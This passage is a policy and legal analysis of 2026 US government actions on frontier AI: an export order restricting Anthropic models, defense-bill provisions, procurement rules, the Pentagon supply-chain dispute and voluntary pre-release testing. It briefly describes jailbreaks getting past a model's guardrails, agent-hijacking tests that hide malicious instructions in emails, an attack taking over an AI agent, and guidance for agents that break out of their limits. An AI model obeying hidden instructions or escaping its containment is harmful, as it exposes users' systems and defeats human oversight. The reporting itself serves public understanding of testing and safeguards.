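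The administration's account was quite different. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the version given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable's guardrails, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

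In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The concern was plausible, since Anthropic itself had said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) is skeptical of the order's legal basis but accepts that the public record gave some factual support to the government's fear of foreign military use.

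It's less clear that officials gave Anthropic a proper chance to respond. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first contacted it that Friday, the day of the order. If so, the request to fix Fable 5, the refusal and the order all came within one working day. The same person said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its launch. Officials could reasonably change their minds after seeing a new jailbreak, but they would then owe the company an explanation of what had changed. This account comes from an anonymous source on Anthropic's side, and the government has not published its own chronology.

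### How access returned

Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 first. It had fewer safeguards, but he could control the risk by choosing its users. In a June 26 letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", and he dropped the license requirement for organizations on an attached list and their foreign employees. But he reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

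Commerce couldn't vet the general public in this way, so Fable 5 needed better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, and said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time. But it would also make Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made promises about later models. In a June 30 letter, Lutnick wrote that the company would "proactively deter and address security risks" and work with the government on standards (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside staff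 and computing power for joint research.

These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic announced them as the government lifted an order that was causing it to lose customers. Lutnick said Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). No statute requires federal approval of an AI model, but Anthropic needed that approval for 18 days.

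### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One is a section of the 2018 act that requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Congress expressly allowed interim controls under this section, such as informing a person that a license is required, so a letter was a legitimate way to impose them.

However, Congress also required agencies to work together to identify such technologies, and to give the public notice and a chance to comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. It's hard to see how Commerce could have completed the process for two models within three days of their release. Commerce might argue that it had already identified a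 broader technology that included them, but Lutnick would have to name that technology.

The other provision lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. It covers items that aren't on the control list, which weakens Legion's argument that no list entry covers access to models in the cloud. But Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. The government could reply that a narrower ban would be easy to evade because Chinese agents can pose as Canadians online. That's a fair practical point, but accepting it would turn a rule about particular countries into a power to restrict nearly anything worldwide.

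The larger question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Case for treating it as an export | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They are the technology itself, and anyone who copies them can run the model | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers | A working exploit might be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool | Most answers are harmless, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole |
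| Any use of the model | Users can exploit its abilities without having the weights | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service |

BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website when the agency issued the order. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the deemed-export argument fails for similar reasons. A user sees an answer, not the weights or code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

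Commerce could respond that modern models are different because of "distillation". Developers can ask a model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers, which passes on some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Engineers can sometimes turn object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) back into something like its source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing a program an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make answering a question one.

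Congress also seems to have thought BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. BIS had supported the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes Lutnick's reading harder to defend, but it isn't conclusive, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

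The diffusion rule would not have solved the problem. GAO found in May that it was still in force, though some commentators assumed in June that it was gone. Commerce could in theory have tried to use the rule's entry 4E091 against Anthropic, even though it had told the industry that it wouldn't enforce it. But the entry controlled model weights, so it would have done little about customers who only sent questions and received answers.

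On balance, Commerce had a good case for controlling exports of the weights but a poor one for requiring a license whenever a foreigner used either model. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least... facially plausible", though he doubted that it clearly covered remote use.

### Whether a court could review it

Congress shielded most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a company usually can't challenge one on the grounds that it was arbitrary. It can still claim that an order violates the Constitution or that the agency exceeded its legal powers, but the second claim is hard to win.

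In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx argued that Commerce had no power to punish carriers for transporting prohibited goods when they didn't know what was in the packages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. The appeals judges did consider whether Commerce had exceeded its powers, so the 2018 act doesn't entirely rule out that kind of challenge.

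Legion had a better argument than FedEx because it could point to years of BIS advice that contradicted the order. But Legion hadn't received the letter itself, and the government could say that Anthropic, not Commerce, chose to cut off American customers. Legion anticipated this response in its complaint, arguing that Anthropic had only "complied with the government's command under threat of enforcement consequences" (quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*).

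Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. That removed the need for an injunction and probably made the rest of the case moot, unless Legion could show that the government was likely to do the same thing again. Courts may never decide whether the order was legal. An agency that can impose a restriction overnight and lift it within weeks has a good chance of avoiding a ruling, even if its legal theory is weak.

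### A power without a procedure

People who think the government needs a way to shut down dangerous AI can point out that it appeared to have one. A credible source warned officials about a model with serious hacking abilities. They took the model out of use the same day, negotiated better safeguards and restored it in under three weeks. A slower process might have given foreign intelligence services those weeks to exploit the jailbreak. The government also had good reason not to publish details of an attack before Anthropic had fixed the problem.

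The order applied only to foreigners, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. A developer that verifies its users' nationality can comply with a similar order and still serve Americans, including any American criminals who know the jailbreak. This is a serious defect in a safety power, and it comes from export law's focus on foreign recipients.

The order also depended on Anthropic running the models on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If the company had published the weights, nobody could have recalled them.

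Critics objected more to how Commerce made the decision than to the idea of blocking a model. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI regulation, told MeriTalk that the government must be able to block models "in extraordinary situations", but he wanted a consistent process protected from "impulse and political favoritism". In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute.

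The fear of favoritism had some basis. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that Lutnick acted out of hostility. Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, not a competitor's model, and Commerce lifted the order once it was satisfied with the safeguards. But the government published no standard that outsiders could use to check whether it had treated Anthropic fairly.

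The critics have the better case. Commerce proved that it could frighten a law-abiding company into withdrawing a model. That is useful in an emergency, but it is much less than a dependable power to stop a model. Lutnick could still have suspended the models on June 12, then given Anthropic written evidence within a few days, a clear test for lifting the suspension and a quick appeal to someone outside Commerce. That would have protected the public at least as well, and a mistaken order might have ended sooner.

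The order also affected companies that never received a letter. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. President Trump's June 2 order had asked only for voluntary testing, but by the end of the month developers had good reason to wonder what would happen if they declined. OpenAI said it didn't think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

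## Defense bills and government purchasing rules

The federal government buys from AI companies, so it can require security and testing as a condition of purchase, even without general power over the industry. Congress sets many of the military's terms in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law on defense policy. The White House budget office sets terms for civilian agencies.

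Congress or the president tells an agency to require something of its suppliers, and the agency writes that requirement into its contracts. If a company signs and doesn't comply, the agency can withhold payment, end the contract or, in serious cases, exclude the company from future contracts. A company that knowingly makes false claims about its compliance may also owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A company that dislikes the requirement can decline the sale.

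### The fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year since 1961, so members use it to carry measures that would struggle to pass alone. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come this way, according to Lawfare. The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, and these bear most directly on safety and security:

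| Section | What it orders | Whom it binds | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon | Within 30 days of each waiver |
| 1512 | A policy on the security of the Pentagon's own AI, and a report on threats | The Pentagon | Report due August 31, 2026 |
| 1513 | A security framework for AI, and contract rules to apply it | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors once the rules exist | Progress update due June 16, 2026 |
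| 1533 | A standard method for assessing the models the Pentagon uses | The Pentagon | Method due June 1, 2027; major systems assessed by January 1, 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee to study and plan for advanced AI | The Pentagon | Report due January 31, 2027; committee ends December 31, 2027 |
| 6601 | National Security Agency guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states | The agency; companies may ignore the guidance | Periodic updates |

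Only section 1513 would impose duties on developers. Its text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Defense Secretary to write a framework covering insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and incident reporting. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems. For those facing the most skilled attackers, contractors would have to provide protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. Few commercial companies would meet this standard without major changes.

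The Secretary must then amend the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework. The requirement covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. A covered system includes its model weights and training data, so if the Pentagon buys a commercial model, the rules could protect the same weights the company uses to serve its other customers. A developer might avoid this by keeping a separate version for the military, especially since Congress also told the Pentagon to tailor the rules narrowly.

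Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, and it told the Secretary to weigh better security against slower AI development. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, three weeks after the act, suggests he would favor speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In July they still listed the framework as something to watch. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to act, but developers have nothing to comply with until the contract rules exist.

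The assessment method in section 1533 is closer to safety testing, but the Pentagon is required to assess only "major" systems, defined as those that have at least 500 users a year and are no longer in research or testing. This could leave out some of the most powerful systems, which may have only a few users, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. Congress also let the Pentagon set the required level of performance.

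Section 1535 mostly requires study, by a committee that the Pentagon had to set up by April 1. The committee must propose a policy for systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence, including guardrails to preserve human decision-making. It has no dedicated staff or budget and needs to meet only once every three months. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had met the April 1 deadline.

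### The fiscal 2027 bill

As of early December 2026, Congress had not finished the next defense act. The House committee approved its version on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House had passed a bill and the Senate committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

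The main obstacles have little to do with AI. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the total defense budget the hardest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to possible renewed military action against Iran. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House also want to add limits on chip exports.

The committee versions include provisions that would bind the military, covering the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and human responsibility for autonomous weapons. One House amendment, Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would have put a condition on suppliers by making some Pentagon contracts depend on an AI "bill of materials", a list of what a system contains. Neither version imposes a general safety duty on frontier developers.

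If the bill dies with this Congress in January, section 1513 will still be in force, since Congress gave it no expiry date.

### Purchasing rules for civilian agencies

Biden's budget office issued two memoranda in 2024 to carry out his AI order. M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 covered how they buy it. Both stayed in force after the order was revoked in January 2025, until President Trump's budget office replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on April 3.

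The new memoranda kept more of the old system than the administration's criticism of Biden would suggest.

| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need extra care | AI that affects people's rights, and AI that affects safety | One "high-impact" category covering both |
| Testing | Tests in realistic conditions before use, and an independent evaluation | Tests before use, and an independent review as part of an impact assessment |
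| People affected | Human review, notice of harmful decisions, some opt-outs and checks for discrimination | Human review and appeals kept; separate duties on notice, opt-outs and discrimination dropped |
| Waivers | Allowed if a requirement would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work | Same grounds; limited pilot projects exempt |
| Contracts | Terms on testing, incidents and the use of government data | Terms on testing, monitoring and the use of government data; preference for American AI |

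In both versions, an agency's chief AI officer grants the waivers and must justify them in writing and report them to the budget office. This is a reasonable safeguard against careless waivers, but a weaker one when an agency's leaders are determined to use a system, because the officer works for them.

These rules depend on how an agency uses a model. A small statistical program that decides who gets disability benefits is high-impact, while a frontier model that drafts press releases probably isn't, even if a hacker could do harm with it. The memoranda also exempt national security systems. The rules protect people from bad government decisions, but they were not designed to test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon.

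A later administration can rewrite the memoranda without asking Congress, but it can't easily drop the subject, because a 2020 law requires the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI and update it every two years for a decade. Congress left most of the content to the budget office. Presidents can also use purchasing rules for very different purposes. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality".

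### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also used its buying power to make a developer remove restrictions. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

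In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. In his January strategy, Hegseth then ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

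On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to demand safety reports, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told defense contractors to stop all business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal determination on March 3. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon after the dispute, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain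 risk’ designation* (2026).

Hegseth had a fair argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a military practice, but neither can remove Amodei. Commanders also need to know that software will work when they rely on it. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch, but they don't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to defense.

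### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Both statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might sabotage or tamper with its systems, but they define that risk differently.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
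| Latest ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also held that the designation violated the statute. The Pentagon's entire case rested on a four-page memo, and it had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the military had installed it. Hegseth had also threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, and his department kept negotiating a contract with it after the designation, which didn't suggest fear of sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

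The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict. In September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said that what mattered under the law was "what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would add others. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of danger Congress meant.

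Both rulings can stand, because the 2018 law doesn't require an adversary or a bad motive. But the majority's reading is hard to limit to Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could describe almost any developer as a risk after a contract dispute. In an October brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that developers can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

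On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would agree to rehear the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch.

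For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. Other federal agencies can buy it. The Pentagon could also withdraw its supply chain risk designation, but it reaffirmed the designation while the appeal was pending, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

### What developers owe if they don't sell to the government

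These statutes and memoranda impose no safety duties on developers that do no government work. But a strict clause in Pentagon contracts could apply to most of the leading American companies, because by July 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI had Pentagon agreements on the same scale as Anthropic's. A company that has tightened security around its model weights for one large customer has little reason to loosen it for the others.

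Purchasing rules give the government leverage only while the company wants the business and the government wants to buy. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. Section 1513 covers only companies with Pentagon agreements, so without one, its security rules would not apply to Anthropic even if Hegseth wrote them. Yet Anthropic makes Mythos 5, the model that Commerce feared foreign military intelligence services would use. Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies, but the budget office's memoranda set no comparable standard for protecting a frontier model's weights.

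## Voluntary government testing before release

With the developer's consent, the government can test a frontier model before release even if it buys nothing from the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with individual companies, the first of which date from 2024. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 called for a separate process, designed mainly by security agencies, for models that are unusually good at hacking. Neither arrangement lets the government block a release.

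### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023. The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. He presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. He told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. Tom's Hardware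 finds that the core work stayed largely the same. That seems right about the testing, though an agency meant to promote American AI has some reason to go easy on American models.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. This brought the total to five companies, not including Meta. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

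The Romanian newspaper Jurnalul reported in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* that officials didn't say which models they had tested or what changes they had negotiated in the new agreements. But OpenAI confirmed that it had provided GPT-5.5 for national security testing before its public release.

CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. It has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, held the job for four days in April. He had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take it, but the White House was reportedly worried about his ties to the company.

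His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. A department official told reporters that the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also run CAISI since Fall left.

By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Congress has never established the center in law, though Representative Jay Obernolte and others have proposed doing so. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rename or redirect it, and probably close it, without a vote in Congress.

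### What a test involves

A test usually starts with the developer giving evaluators access to a model that has weaker safeguards than the public version, or none. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it is unable to write one or was trained not to. The difference matters because an attacker who finds a jailbreak can get past the refusals.

The evaluators then give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software and writing code that exploits it. They can score many of these tasks automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. They also run older models on the same tasks for comparison. Separate tests can measure how hard it is to get past the model's safeguards.

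Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which evaluators need when the test questions themselves would reveal secrets, such as those about nuclear weapons. CAISI can tell the developer what it found, but the developer decides what to do about it.

Voluntary testing can work well. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said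 CAISI offers technical and national security expertise that complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

### Two published evaluations

In December 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1. The American team gave it 40 public cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 18 of them (45 percent), and the best older model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent). o1 solved three cryptography problems that none of the older models solved.

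This was a useful early sign of progress, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform in real attacks. Public challenges are tidier than a company's network, and solutions to some of them may have been in the training data. The testers also had limited time, and people who spend longer with a model often get better results from it. The institutes published their results about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, so the public could not have used them to object to the release.

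CAISI's largest early publication under its new name was a September 2025 evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on its own servers.

In a test of agent hijacking, evaluators gave agents an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions. In another test, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

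The hijacking result matters to anyone thinking of building an agent on DeepSeek, because an agent's user wants the safeguards to work. The jailbreak result is less informative about criminals, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a criminal can retrain the model to remove its refusals, however strong they were. Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that American AI was far ahead, which is a reason to read the summary with some care, though CAISI did publish its methods and scores.

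CAISI later published assessments of two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the agency has revealed little about how it evaluates language models. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports had suddenly stopped, and in November the Associated Press said it had stopped publishing research.

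It still publishes some guidance. In the fall, it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for developers to follow if an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says these include confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. This guidance is valuable, but it doesn't show how a particular model performed.

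### Claude Mythos Preview and the canceled signing

The Trump administration had little interest in examining models before release until the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview did much to change that. Anthropic announced the model in April and offered it only to selected organizations. It could find highly complex software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said the model had already found thousands (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

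These were Anthropic's own claims, but governments, banks and utility companies took them seriously. The same ability helps both attackers and defenders. A hospital's software supplier can fix the flaws if it gets the model first, but if a criminal does, the hospital may learn of them during an attack. The administration could therefore treat early access as a matter of national security, which it cared about, without accepting the broader safety arguments made under Biden, which it had rejected.

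By May 4 there were reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review, mainly because of Mythos. CAISI announced its three new agreements the next day. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change from an approach that had put rapid innovation first.

The administration was divided, however. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate before the order appeared. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump called off a signing planned for May 21 hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes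 the decision to worries about American competitiveness.

Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. The original draft requested access up to 90 days before release, and the final version cut this to up to 30. BGR calls the result "scaled-back", while Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, finds it nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Both descriptions could be fair, since changing one number leaves almost all the text intact. The change matters because leading developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could take up much of a model's time at the frontier.

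### The order of June 2, 2026

Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has five sections. The president cited "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as his authority, without naming a particular statute. He didn't need one, because the order only instructs agencies and invites companies to cooperate.

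**Section 1** sets out the policy. It praises the administration for removing regulation but accepts that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations".

Section 2 covers the defense of computer systems, mostly with 30-day deadlines. It directed the Pentagon and other agencies to prioritize protecting their networks. CISA was to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help those agencies, local governments, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to AI security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute fixes. These instructions may do more for everyday security than the testing program, but they don't require developers to make their models safer.

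Section 3, which contains the testing program, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to carry out two tasks in consultation with the White House and NIST.

The first was to create a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order doesn't mention CAISI, and NIST has only a consulting role, even though CAISI had been testing models for nearly two years.

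The second was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure

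Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause stops officials from using section 3 to require licenses or other approval, but it does not limit their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. It therefore does not rule out the government blocking a model. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5.

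Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It creates no new offense and doesn't make developers liable for weak safeguards.

Under the usual legal provisions in Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for longer than agreed, the developer couldn't sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law. The order has no expiry date, and a president can revoke it at any time.

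### When the 30 days begin and end

The executive order gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". A&O Shearman reports this timing correctly, but many other accounts do not. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) put the government's review 30 days before "a full public release", and Morrison Foerster wrote that it came before "deployment".

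Suppose a developer plans to give a model to several banks and security companies on October 1 and to the public on November 15. The government could get access as early as September 1, 30 days before these partners and nearly eleven weeks before the public. If the public release were instead planned for October 2, the government's access could still begin no earlier than September 1. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and the public's.

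The order's actual wording suits a model like Mythos Preview better than the version reported in the press. Anthropic gave that model only to selected organizations, so a review tied to public release might never have happened. The wording also lets the government check a model before outside partners receive it, which matters because a thief could steal access from any of them. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offers the government two days is still within the order's terms.

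### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The 60 days ran out on Saturday, August 1. On Monday, August 3, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it or when companies would begin to use it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

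Officials presented the document to industry on August 4. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI attended, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. People briefed on the meetings described the contents to the press, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they are released.
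- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Later training can change a model's abilities and safeguards, so testing a nearly finished model gives results more relevant to what the public will get. By then, however, the company has already spent the money to develop the model and has probably chosen a launch date.

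The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Since nobody can recall published weights, a test before release should be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The administration may have been worried about discouraging American open models, but it told companies it was considering adding them to the testing.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. At the August meeting, however, officials didn't let them scan or photograph the final version, so they were working largely from memory. Sources said it was still unclear how a company should approach the government, who would review its model and which models counted. One source summarized the definition of those models as "you know what I mean". A White House official said work on implementation was continuing. CBS News' *White House framework for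 testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on September 10 that the administration had not published the document.

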